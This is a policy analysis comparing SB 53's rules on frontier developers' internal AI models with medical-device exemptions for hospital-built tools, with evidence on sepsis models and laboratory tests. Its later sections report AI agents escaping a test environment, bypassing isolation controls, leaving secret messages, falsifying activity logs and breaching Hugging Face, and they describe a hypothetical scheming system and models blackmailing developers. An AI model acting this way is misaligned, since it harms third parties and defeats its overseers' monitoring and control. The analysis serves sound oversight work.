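Under SB 53's whistleblower rules, a developer may not punish an employee in a safety role for reporting a serious danger, or a breach of the law, to the state's attorney general or a federal authority. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. Engineers outside the safety teams still have California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 expressly leaves intact for employees who report breaches of the act, but they lack the anonymous internal channel. Article 5(5) has no whistleblower provision.

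### Where the two sets of duties differ

A hospital must publicly name every in-house device, but neither California's law nor New York's requires a developer to list its internal models. Maheshwari and colleagues suggest that risk reports can generally focus on the most capable or most dangerous internal model. That is sensible for a company with dozens of experimental models, since a full report on each would mostly waste time. But the company could still include a one-line entry for each of the others. Without such a list, outsiders cannot ask about a model that the company has never mentioned.

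The hospital also has to meet safety requirements that it did not write. A frontier developer, by contrast, sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and decides what to do when a model crosses them. SB 53 holds the developer to those promises, so a company can lower its legal risk by promising less or by writing a vague framework, which is harder to breach than a precise one. Publication limits this somewhat, because rivals, researchers and customers can compare frameworks, and a developer that weakens its own has to explain why. It would be hard to do much better in 2026 with a fixed list like Annex I, because there is no agreed test for whether a research model is safe to use.

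The duty in California's SB 53 to summarise "any assessment" of internal risk has a related weakness. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a company must report only when it carries out an assessment, and the law sets no minimum for the assessment, the company has a reason to do fewer or weaker ones. SB 53 limits this problem by requiring developers to explain in their frameworks how they assess internal risk and to follow those frameworks, but developers still decide how thorough their assessments will be.

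The authorities' powers differ too. A device regulator may ask the hospital for its test data. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services receives a summary, and Kwon and Casper point out that the law gives it neither the underlying evaluation data nor an independent way to verify the summary. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law as trusting companies to manage their risks while empowering government bodies to check their claims. The checking is much less developed than the trusting so far, and the report says California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

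SB 53 doesn't let the state stop internal use either. Only the attorney general can seek its civil penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. That maximum is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. New York's law allows up to $3 million for a repeat violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. A hospital that breaks the exemption's conditions may have to switch off its module until it obtains a certificate, which could hurt more than a fine if doctors rely on the module every day.

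AI law is stricter than medical device law about regular reporting, which suits a model that may change every week. A hospital can use its module for ten years without sending the authority anything, unless national law requires it to. Belgium, for example, requires hospitals to declare their in-house manufacturing to the AFMPS. A frontier developer in California must send its summaries without being asked and report qualifying incidents by a deadline, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

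Secrecy limits what the reports can achieve. SB 53 allows officials to share incident reports and whistleblowers' reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government. It does not extend this permission to summaries of internal risk, and it requires the Office of Emergency Services to restrict them to staff who need to know. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing, because assessments of internal models may be among the best sources of information relevant to national security. It is odd to keep this information within a state emergency office, although some secrecy is necessary because a summary could describe a weakness that an attacker might use.

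### Eight Belgian hospitals

None of the hospital's conditions requires an official to review the file before the module reaches patients. The system therefore assumes that a hospital recognises its software as a medical device, knows about Article 5(5) and meets the conditions. In 2023 the AFMPS tested the first two assumptions by visiting eight randomly chosen hospitals in Flanders, Brussels and Wallonia. Two were university hospitals, four were medium-sized or large, and two were smaller.

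The inspectors asked the people responsible for IT whether their hospital wrote its own software, whether any of it was a medical device, and whether the hospital had taken Article 5(5) into account. Three of the eight hospitals wrote software, mostly for administration, billing, archiving and internal communication. Software for those purposes does not count as a medical device. One hospital had a module in its electronic patient record that used recorded data and current vital signs to assign each intensive-care patient to a risk class. This module is a medical device and closely resembles the one in the running example.

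The AFMPS found that the hospitals it visited generally knew little or nothing about the legal conditions and so did not take sufficient account of them. The hospitals also had little expertise in deciding whether software was a device. By then, the conditions had applied to such software for about two years.

Eight hospitals are too few to show how common in-house software is. If three of eight random hospitals write software, the true share could plausibly be from about 9 to 76 percent, and the share with a software device could be from under 1 to about 53 percent. The finding that hospitals generally don't know the conditions well is firmer. The AFMPS gives no count, but "generally" can be read as at least five of the eight. If nine in ten Belgian hospitals knew the conditions well, fewer than one in 2,000 random samples of eight would include five or more that didn't.

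It is less clear what the hospitals' ignorance shows about compliance. Seven of them had no software device to apply the conditions to, so they had little reason to study them. The inspectors also spoke to IT managers, who may know less about device law than laboratory staff or medical physicists. But an IT manager may not know about a dosage spreadsheet that a doctor wrote for one ward, so the visits could have missed some devices. And the one hospital that did have a device was using it in intensive care, where errors matter most.

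The visits do not show whether that module was unsafe, since a hospital can test software carefully without knowing about Article 5(5) or build a bad tool despite perfect paperwork. But a hospital that does not know it is a manufacturer will not publish a declaration, so outsiders will not know there is anything to inspect. Several hospitals told the AFMPS that they were interested in developing such software in future, and the agency concluded that its inspection programmes should include it.

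### SB 53's first year

Frontier developers can hardly claim not to know the rules. They employ policy staff, they took part in the debate over California's AI laws, and several had published safety frameworks before the state required them. Doubts about their compliance mostly concern what the law requires and whether outsiders can tell if developers are following it.

Very little of the record is public. Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center lets developers submit confidential incident reports and summaries of internal risk, but the public cannot obtain either through a records request. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company files its summaries on time or what they contain. Even Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at a hearing on 10 August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with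 SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

The hearing followed the first major test of the law's incident rules. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing, some of them built on an unreleased model, escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. This was not strictly internal deployment, because the agents were not doing the company's work, but California's reporting duty also covers incidents in testing. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told the hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

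Arnold and Llerena had reached a more cautious version of that conclusion in July. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury or a realised catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have met the first parts of this test, although public reports did not yet show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. They considered the last part the hardest to satisfy, because the hack had injured nobody and caused limited financial damage.

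Later evidence strengthens the case for a report. In late August the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation. According to Mission Local, it found that agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their own activity logs. Falsified logs look very much like deception meant to undermine monitoring. Whether they also show a materially higher risk of catastrophe is still debatable, but the state official had spoken more than two weeks before the findings came out. If a law requires a report only after someone has established deception, the report will often come too late or not at all.

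The 15-day deadline also depends on the developer noticing the problem, because it runs from discovery. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The state alleges that the company had ignored or missed earlier signs. A developer with weak monitoring will discover fewer incidents and so report fewer, although its failure to notice them may be what a regulator most needs to know.

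OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack voluntarily and let outside investigators in, which gave the public far more information than a minimal report to the state would have. But OpenAI also set the terms of the investigation. Mission Local reports that the investigators could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had detected irregularities in May, and that they agreed not to assess whether its safeguards or response had been adequate. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's disclosure. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* says that none of these incidents triggered SB 53.

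One accusation does concern a breach of the act itself. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a complaint by the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including on the danger of losing control of a model. If that commitment forms part of OpenAI's framework, breaking it would violate SB 53. The complaint was about released models, whose makers must publish something that outsiders can compare with the framework. Outsiders couldn't see an equivalent failure over the research model, because the summary of its risks is confidential.

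The state has meanwhile relied on broader powers. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI in September, and in November the attorney general sued. The caption of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. This does not mean the state found that OpenAI complied with SB 53, since an unfair competition claim can rest on the breach of another statute. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the lawsuit also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations. No court has yet ruled on these allegations, but even with the power to issue subpoenas, the attorney general was evidently dissatisfied with what the company had handed over.

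From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymised, combined details of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The law does not require the report to cover the summaries of internal risk or list the developers that have filed them. If the office keeps the threshold it applied in August, the report may also omit the escapes of 2026.

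## Evidence on the safety of medical tools that skipped review

Hospitals and laboratories have used their own tools on patients for decades and have published some of the results, whereas AI developers have reported on their internal models under state law for less than a year, and mostly in confidence. The published medical record includes hospital-built software that probably saved lives and laboratory tests that did not work. Which outcome is more typical is unclear, because nobody knows how many such tools are in use. Most of the evidence is American, so it is little help in judging whether the EU's conditions make exempt tools safer.

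### Hospital-built software and patients' survival

Kaiser Permanente owns 21 hospitals in northern California. Its researchers built a model that estimates, every hour, the risk that a patient on an ordinary ward will die there or need an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. Ward staff do not see the score, because Kaiser wanted to spare them frequent alerts. When a patient's risk reaches 8 percent, a specially trained nurse working remotely checks the record and contacts a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who assesses the patient and calls the doctor.

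Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, studied the alert system as Kaiser introduced it in stages at 19 hospitals between August 2016 and February 2019. They compared 15,487 hospital stays in which the alert went off with 28,462 in which it would have gone off if the hospital had been using it. After adjusting for age, severity of illness and other differences, they found patients were 16 percent less likely to die within 30 days where the system was running (95 percent confidence interval, 10 to 22 percent).

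Kaiser Permanente (2020) reported unadjusted 30-day mortality of 15.8 percent with the system and 20.4 percent without it, a relative difference of about 23 percent. Adjustment removed more than a quarter of this apparent benefit, but the remaining benefit is still large, at roughly three deaths avoided for every hundred stays with an alert.

Kaiser randomised the launch order only among the first three hospitals. The comparison group also included patients from the year before the launch, so other improvements in care could account for some of the difference, although the researchers adjusted for trends over time. The programme also included rapid-response nurses at each hospital, who were on duty around the clock with no regular patients of their own and might have saved some of the same people without an algorithm. The study is good evidence for the whole programme, but it can't show how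 much the model contributed.

The University of California San Diego built a model called COMPOSER to detect sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment matters in sepsis, and the model alerts emergency nurses before the signs are obvious. It classes a patient as indeterminate if their data look too unlike the cases it was trained on. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 sepsis patients treated before the launch with 1,152 treated in the five months after it, at two emergency departments. After the launch, 9.5 percent died in hospital, compared with the 11.4 percent expected from a statistical forecast based on the earlier period. That is 22 fewer deaths than forecast.

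This result is much more fragile than Kaiser's. Mortality before the launch was 10.3 percent, so the observed drop was only 0.8 points. The other 1.1 points depend on a forecast that mortality would have risen without the model. The fall was statistically significant at one hospital but not at the other. Both departments switched to the model, so there was no comparison group from the same months. The researchers also did not measure how false alarms affected patients without sepsis, some of whom may have received antibiotics they did not need.

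Boussina and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the benefit. Patients got antibiotics sooner when a nurse responded to the alert by saying she would notify a doctor immediately. But nurses may have given that response mostly for the patients who looked sickest, and doctors would have hurried to treat those patients anyway.

A randomised trial avoids most of these problems. NEJM Journal Watch summarises one of about 60,000 admissions to 74 hospital units in two health systems. The investigators randomly assigned units to use an early-warning algorithm based on nurses' notes or to continue usual care. In-hospital mortality was 0.55 percent with the algorithm and 0.95 percent without it, or one death avoided for every 250 patients. The trial is strong evidence that this kind of software can save lives, but another hospital's version might not. The same summary describes the results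 for systems based on vital signs and laboratory values as mixed.

Few hospital tools get this kind of test. *Predicting Patient Deterioration*, a review of 46 papers on such tools, found that 37 only developed or tested models on old records and one was a randomised trial. Six of the papers came from a single line of research at Kaiser and the University of Chicago. *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, a commentary on the San Diego study, says that medical AI in general is rarely tested this way, and that few of the models that do reach randomised trials show a meaningful benefit to patients.

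Published reports of a hospital withdrawing its own software because it harmed patients are hard to find. This is only weak evidence of safety, because a hospital that switches off a disappointing tool has little to gain from writing about it. Even changes to successful tools normally go unreported. At Kaiser's two pilot hospitals, clinicians could see the scores on a dashboard that refreshed every six hours. Kaiser later hid the scores and sent the alerts to remote nurses. Outsiders know about this change because Kaiser, unlike most hospitals, has a research division that publishes its work.

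### Epic's sepsis model, a product that also escaped review

Commercial software can reach patients without premarket review too. Epic Systems, an electronic health record company, released a sepsis model in 2018. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it, although the FDA had not reviewed it.

In 2021, researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, published a test of the model on their own patients. According to NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, 2,552 of the 38,455 hospital stays involved sepsis, and the model missed 1,709 of those, or 67 percent. It still sent alerts for 18 percent of patients, so only about one alert in eight concerned someone with sepsis. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* adds that the patients the model could have helped most, those it flagged and clinicians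 had missed, made up only 7 percent of the sepsis patients.

A model's accuracy is usually summarized by its AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition than to one who doesn't. A coin toss has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The Michigan researchers measured 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites.

Much of the gap comes from how each side defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong on its own terms, but he objects that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considers too imprecise to be useful to doctors. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so the model was partly detecting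 what the staff already knew.

A model with a high miss rate can still be useful. Kaiser's alert catches only 49 percent of the patients who go on to deteriorate, and its AUC is 0.82. But only 8 percent of stays in Kaiser's study reached the alert threshold, and a nurse followed up each live alert. A hospital that uses an equally accurate model without nurses to follow up may benefit little.

Later studies support the Michigan finding and show that the model's accuracy varied widely between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combined three studies, with a total cohort of more than 920,000, and found an AUC of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in individual validations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

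Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across sites, and the old version's from 0.65 to 0.84. The 2021 figures therefore don't describe Epic's current product. They still matter to many patients, because more than 100 health organisations were using the original version in August 2025, by Epic's count.

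Even the new version produces many false alarms. When Wong and colleagues set it to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. To catch that share, the University of Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 on the model's 100-point scale, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. At Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed many more patients with sepsis. All four health systems had first tuned the model on their own records, so a hospital that skips this step may do worse. The study measured how well the model predicts sepsis, not whether fewer patients died.

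Premarket review might have stopped the first version if the reviewer had asked how Epic defined sepsis. But Epic had respectable results from three sites, and a reviewer might have accepted them. The differences between hospitals also support relying on local knowledge, since no single approval could have established which threshold Michigan should use.

Researchers could expose the model's weaknesses because many hospitals ran the same software and could compare results. Nobody can make that comparison for a tool that exists in only one hospital, such as the intensive-care module.

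### How many hospitals test their own tools

The best figures on local testing come from an annual survey by the American Hospital Association, which Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analysed for the US government in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. In 2024, 71 percent of hospitals used predictive models in their electronic records, and half of those, or about 35 percent of all hospitals, used at least one model they had developed themselves. This share is not really comparable with the one in eight hospitals that Belgian inspectors found with an in-house software device, because the American survey also counts tools for billing and scheduling, which are not medical devices.

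In the survey, hospitals reported what share of their models they had evaluated on their own data. The table shows the percentage of hospitals using such models that had evaluated all or most of them this way.

| Type of evaluation | All hospitals, 2023 | All hospitals, 2024 | Independent hospitals, 2024 | Members of hospital systems, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% | 41% | 76% |
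| Bias between groups of patients | 44% | 57% | 31% | 62% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after introduction | Not asked | 58% | 38% | 62% |

The overall trend is encouraging, but the gap between independent hospitals and those in larger systems is growing. Independent hospitals were no more likely to have tested all or most of their models for accuracy in 2024 than in 2023, when 44 percent had done so. Among hospitals with predictive models, only 23 percent of independent hospitals used one they had built themselves, compared with 55 percent of hospitals in larger systems.

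Few hospitals reported doing no testing. More answered "don't know" when asked about accuracy (15 percent), bias (21 percent) and monitoring (18 percent). The survey went to the person who knew most about each hospital's information technology, usually the chief information officer. If that person doesn't know whether anyone has checked the models for bias, the hospital probably has no one clearly in charge of checking.

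These figures are also self-reported, and come from the 51 percent of hospitals that responded. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for differences in size, ownership and region, but weighting can't correct for hospitals that ignored the survey because they had nothing good to report. "Evaluated" could also mean anything from a year-long study with an independent statistician to an afternoon spent comparing some scores with patient records.

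Hospitals that build their own tools seem to test more. A study in *Health Affairs*, with figures close to those from the 2023 survey, found that 61 percent of hospitals with predictive models had tested them for accuracy and 44 percent for bias. According to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, better-funded hospitals that developed their own models were more likely to run such tests. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports the same difference between these hospitals and those that relied on their electronic records supplier.

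This finding modestly supports the view that makers know their tools best. A hospital that can afford data scientists can both build models and test them, so the extra testing may have nothing to do with building a tool. The survey also asked about all of a hospital's models together, so a hospital with ten purchased models and one of its own could answer "most" without having tested its own.

A model that a hospital hasn't tested is also riskier if the hospital built it than if it bought it. The supplier has usually tried a purchased model somewhere, but the intensive-care module has had no testing at all if the data team behind it didn't test it.

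### The FDA's twenty faulty laboratory tests

American laboratory-developed tests have the longest record of any unreviewed medical tools. Most have reached patients without FDA review, but the laboratories themselves need a federal certificate under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), which set standards for staff, equipment and quality control.

In November 2015 the FDA published 20 case studies of laboratory-developed tests that it believed had harmed or might have harmed patients. The Association for Molecular Pathology's *Facts FDA Ignored* (2015) answered them case by case a month later. Both organizations had an interest in the outcome, since the association represents professionals who develop such tests and the FDA wanted more authority over the tests.

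| Test | The FDA's complaint | The association's reply |
|---|---|---|
| OvaSure, a screening test for ovarian cancer | The laboratory had not shown that it detected cancer, and it gave false positives | The test did lack validity, but better CLIA oversight would have stopped it |
| Whooping cough test | False positives led doctors to declare an outbreak that did not exist | The test was sound, doctors misread the results, and no patient came to harm |
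| Vitamin D test | Poor calibration gave wrong results | The company found the problem itself and told doctors, and the FDA showed no harm |
| Blood test for a virus called XMRV in chronic fatigue syndrome | Later research disproved the link between virus and illness | Laboratories detected the virus correctly, and doctors probably relied little on the result |
| Duke University test for choosing chemotherapy | Errors in the data and no clinical validation | A researcher had falsified data, and no clinic offered the test in ordinary care |

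The Association for Molecular Pathology concluded that FDA oversight might have prevented harm from only a few of the 20 tests. Some of its objections are convincing. For example, it is hard to count OvaCheck, another ovarian cancer test on the FDA's list, as evidence of harm to patients, because no patient took it. Other scientists reanalysed the published data and found serious flaws, so the test never went on sale in the United States.

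Other replies from the association are weaker. It repeatedly answers that a competent doctor would have confirmed a result before acting on it. That is true, but doctors are supposed to do this even when a test works. A doctor has some reason to believe a positive screening result, and patients did act on bad results. In a later discussion paper, the FDA refers to ovarian cancer screening tests that were found not to work only after women without symptoms had undergone unnecessary major surgery.

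The association argued that a modernised CLIA programme with outside medical experts would have properly judged OvaSure and tests that supposedly diagnosed fibromyalgia or predicted heart disease. It therefore accepted that the existing programme had let dubious tests through. Both sides wanted somebody outside the laboratory to check whether a test's results meant anything for patients, but they disagreed about who that should be. Laboratory managers interviewed by Pew Charitable Trusts (2021) also worried about cost, delay and lost innovation, but generally agreed that well-designed FDA oversight could make tests safer and more rigorous.

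Laboratory-developed tests have also done a great deal of good, which a list of failures leaves out. One of the FDA's own examples was a blood test that screens for extra chromosomes in a fetus. The association cites an economic analysis that found the test could cut invasive follow-up procedures by 60 percent and the loss of healthy fetuses from those procedures by 73.5 percent. The older screening test wrongly flags 5 to 6 percent of pregnancies for Down syndrome, compared with a reported false-positive rate of 0.08 percent for the newer one. The FDA had not cleared the older test for this use either, so patients who avoided unreviewed tests would have had no alternative.

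FDA approval does not guarantee benefit. The association cites the prostate-specific antigen test, which an American expert panel advised against using for screening after the FDA had approved it. The test led to biopsies and cancer diagnoses for many men whose tumours would never have killed them. Here, too, the problem was how doctors acted on the results, since the test measured what it was supposed to measure.

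### Accurate measurement and useful results

The XMRV case shows why people can disagree about whether the same laboratory's tests are safe. One person may be judging analytical validity, which is a test's ability to detect its target, such as a virus or a mutation. Another may be judging clinical validity, which is the link between that finding and the patient's disease. According to the association, laboratories were good at detecting XMRV, but detecting it gave patients no information about chronic fatigue.

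Proficiency testing mainly checks analytical validity. An organiser sends the same samples to many laboratories, which analyse them without knowing the answers, and then compares the results. This is probably the fairest way to compare laboratory-developed tests with FDA-approved ones, because every laboratory analyses the same samples.

Even so, specialists have reached opposite conclusions from the same data. The SPOT/Dx pilot study examined laboratory-developed tests that read tumour DNA to help doctors choose cancer drugs. It reported weaknesses in these tests, including disagreements with an FDA-approved test. In 2024, Zehir, Nardi and colleagues reanalysed the data with the methods that proficiency programmes normally use, and judged the laboratories' performance on two important cancer genes, KRAS and NRAS, to be excellent (*SPOT/Dx pilot reanalysis and college of American pathologists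 proficiency testing*).

The choice of method matters because someone has to decide what counts as an error. Suppose a sample contains a mutation in 3 percent of its DNA, and a laboratory misses it using a test that only claims to detect mutations above 5 percent. A strict assessor would count this as an error, while a lenient one would say that the test performed as described. The strict view makes sense for the patient, since the drug either suits the tumour or does not. The lenient assessor could reply that the doctor knew the test's limit when ordering it.

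The reanalysis by Zehir and colleagues weakens the claim that unreviewed cancer tests are generally inaccurate. It doesn't extend to a test like OvaSure, because a laboratory could measure every protein in that test perfectly, pass every round of proficiency testing, and still report results that lead healthy women to have surgery.

### Theranos

The most notorious user of the exemption was Theranos, a Californian company that promised to run many tests on a few drops of blood. It analysed some samples in its own laboratories on devices it had designed, and sold the results to patients. Because it did not sell the devices to other laboratories, it could treat its tests as laboratory-developed and offer nearly all of them without FDA review. Progress Educational Trust's *FDA concerned over lab test loophole* links to press coverage that called this "the loophole that Theranos used".

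In 2016 federal inspectors reported that failings at Theranos's California laboratory put patients in immediate jeopardy. The company then voided two years of results from its Edison devices. In 2022 a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors but acquitted her on the charges involving patients.

Theranos is better evidence about the controls that remain when a tool skips review than about how often honest hospital laboratories make errors, because the company deceived its investors. CLIA inspectors found the problems only after patients and their doctors had relied on the results for years. The harm could spread without the devices leaving the company's premises, since the results went to anyone who had given blood at one of its collection points. The exemption also treated a hospital laboratory with a few hundred patients the same as a start-up that planned to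 test the whole country.

### Why the harm rate is unknown

We can't calculate how often exempt tools cause harm because there is no count of the patients they have harmed or of the patients they have been used on. The dispute over Lyme disease tests shows how easily people can use a misleading figure instead. The FDA had described eight false positives from a laboratory that had run 50,000 to 70,000 tests. The Association for Molecular Pathology divided eight by 50,000 and concluded that only 0.016 percent of the tests were falsely positive.

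But the eight errors were only the ones somebody had noticed, and nobody had rechecked the other tests. The same reply states that Lyme tests of every kind commonly give false positives because they are designed to catch as many cases as possible. The two statements can't both be right, and the second is much more believable.

The number of tests is just as uncertain. The association calls the FDA's 20 examples a tiny fraction of "thousands" of laboratory-developed tests, but soon after praises the benefits of "hundreds of thousands" of them. Twenty bad tests would be 0.4 percent of 5,000 but 0.01 percent of 200,000. Progress Educational Trust reports that some representatives at a 2015 congressional hearing criticised the FDA for finding only 20 examples. Twenty is a minimum, though, and reflects the difficulty of looking for bad tests more than the number that exist.

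Software is no easier to count. The American survey counts hospitals that use self-built models, so a hospital with one model counts the same as a hospital with sixty. In the EU, someone could in principle add up the in-house devices that hospitals declare, but the total would omit hospitals that don't know the rule.

Incident reports are a poor substitute because careful makers find and report more problems. The vitamin D laboratory, for example, appeared on the FDA's list after it discovered its own mistake and wrote to doctors.

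Published successes are skewed the other way. If 100 hospitals each built a tool that had no effect and tested it at the usual 5 percent significance level, two or three would find a significant benefit by chance, and those would be the most likely to submit a paper to a journal. Kaiser's result is too strong to explain this way. San Diego's is weaker, since about one in 70 tools with no effect would do as well by chance. Kaiser and San Diego also have research departments, large sets of records and staff who specialise in this work. Boussina and colleagues say that other kinds of hospital need to test the model before relying on their findings.

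Hospitals can build prediction tools that help patients, at least when they also pay people to respond to the alerts. Laboratories have sold worthless tests, and ordinary laboratory inspections did not stop them. But this evidence does not show whether exempt tools are more or less dangerous on average than reviewed ones. That would require comparing patients whose hospitals used in-house tools with similar patients whose hospitals used reviewed products for the same purpose. The proficiency studies come closest, but they compare how accurately laboratories read samples rather than patient outcomes.

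A single hospital could hardly settle the question for its own tool. If it uses the intensive-care module on 1,000 patients and finds no injuries, the true rate could still be as high as three in 1,000, and that assumes staff would have recognised any injury. Proving a benefit is harder. San Diego reported a fall in mortality from 11.4 to 9.5 percent, and a randomised trial with an 80 percent chance of detecting that improvement would need about 4,000 patients in each group. San Diego's two emergency departments treated about 220 patients with sepsis a month, so the trial would have taken them three years. A hospital with a tenth as many patients would need thirty years, and would have replaced the software several times before the trial ended.

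## How AI models used only inside a company can cause harm

An exempt medical tool can hurt a patient by giving a wrong result that leads to the wrong treatment or none. The research model has no patients or customers, so it would harm the public less directly. Someone inside the company could misuse the model, a thief could copy it, or the model could pursue aims that its developer never intended. Even if nobody breaks a rule, AI research could speed up so much that governments and the public have no time to prepare for the results, and the few people who control the best models could gain power that outsiders cannot see.

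Maheshwari and colleagues set out a way to analyse misuse and unintended aims in their 2026 guide for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They consider threats from insiders, such as employees or contractors, and from the model itself. Either could sabotage the company's AI research, help to cause a catastrophe such as a biological attack, or copy the model's weights out of the company's control. They then assess whether the insider or the model has the means, motive and opportunity to do so.

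A developer that can rule out any one of these has an argument that internal use is safe, but some arguments stay valid longer than others. The argument that a research model is too weak at hacking to do damage may stop being true within months. A developer that relies on access controls and monitoring instead has to keep attacking them to check that they still work. Maheshwari and colleagues expect developers to depend increasingly on evidence that a model has no inclination to cause harm, which is hard to measure because a model may behave well only during tests.

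The guide deliberately leaves out honest mistakes, such as faulty code from a model attempting a task beyond its abilities. Yet most of the known harm from exempt medical tools came from honest mistakes, though Theranos was one exception. The research model could likewise introduce a bug into the code that tests its successor for dangerous behaviour, which could allow a dangerous model to pass.

### Misuse by people with access

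An employee could ask a helpful-only model for help with a cyberattack, and it would probably comply. Stix and colleagues add that the employee might rewrite the model's standing instructions to serve his own interest. They give a small example from xAI's chatbot Grok 3, whose instructions reportedly told it at one point to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Outsiders had a chance to notice because Grok 3 was public, but only colleagues could notice a similar change to an internal model.

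Anthropic has disclosed a much larger opportunity for misuse. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters that stop its models from helping to build biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the models through these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic concedes in its report that many vendors' checks could not have stopped someone seeking such a weapon. The setting that turned off the filters was meant only for internal use. It also turned off logging, which would make any misuse harder to find afterwards.

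A developer that defends weaker safeguards by saying it knows its users, as Kwon and Casper describe, could hardly claim to know 50,000 contractors whom other companies had vetted. The contractors may have done nothing wrong with their access, and some of the models were probably also available to the public, with filters.

### Theft of the model

Someone who steals a model's weights can retrain the model to undo its safety training, or use it to speed up their own AI research. The thief still has the copy even if the developer changes its passwords afterwards.

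An internal model is usually more valuable to a thief than a released one because it is usually more capable. Keeping a model internal probably doesn't make theft more likely, since Maheshwari and colleagues judge that outsiders would find it no easier to steal than a released model, and possibly harder. But the gap in capability could grow if companies hold back the models that help most with research to keep them from competitors. A thief would then have a model whose abilities the public had never seen, and defenders would have had no chance to prepare for it.

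This danger is still mostly a prediction. The forum users gained access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 but were not reported to have copied its weights.

### Models with aims their developer did not intend

Researchers call a model misaligned if its goals, and therefore its behaviour, depart from what its developer intended. Stix and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. Training may reward the wrong behaviour, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work. Or a model may behave well in training but differently in real use because the situations differ too much. In the worst case, which they call scheming, a model pursues unintended goals covertly and strategically.

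In one hypothetical case, a company tells a highly advanced system to improve AI research. The system cuts the cost of training to a third, so the staff give it more computing power and more freedom. It then runs into legal questions, lengthy ethics reviews and people who want to change its instructions. Whenever it gets past one of these obstacles by quietly working around a rule, the resulting progress counts as success. After enough repetition, gaining resources and avoiding interference become habits that persist beyond any single task. By the time the staff find out, the system runs so much of the company that they may be unable to take back control, and it could use its position to attack critical infrastructure outside the company.

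The most disputable step in this account is the claim that a model that learns to cheat on tests will develop a lasting drive for power. Stix and colleagues present the idea that complex goals naturally lead to power-seeking as a hypothesis. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) makes a more modest comparison, to an employee who misuses authorised access. On that view, a model can do harm without seeking power if it has permissions and a goal the organisation did not set. The paper notes that models have already blackmailed developers or users in research settings.

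### The incidents of 2026

The earlier part of the story has since happened at OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the July attack on Hugging Face mainly to a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI was running the model on 898 security exercises, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Agents that got stuck bypassed the controls meant to isolate them, pooled their work and searched other companies' systems for answers.

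Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also reached systems belonging to users of other services. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure.

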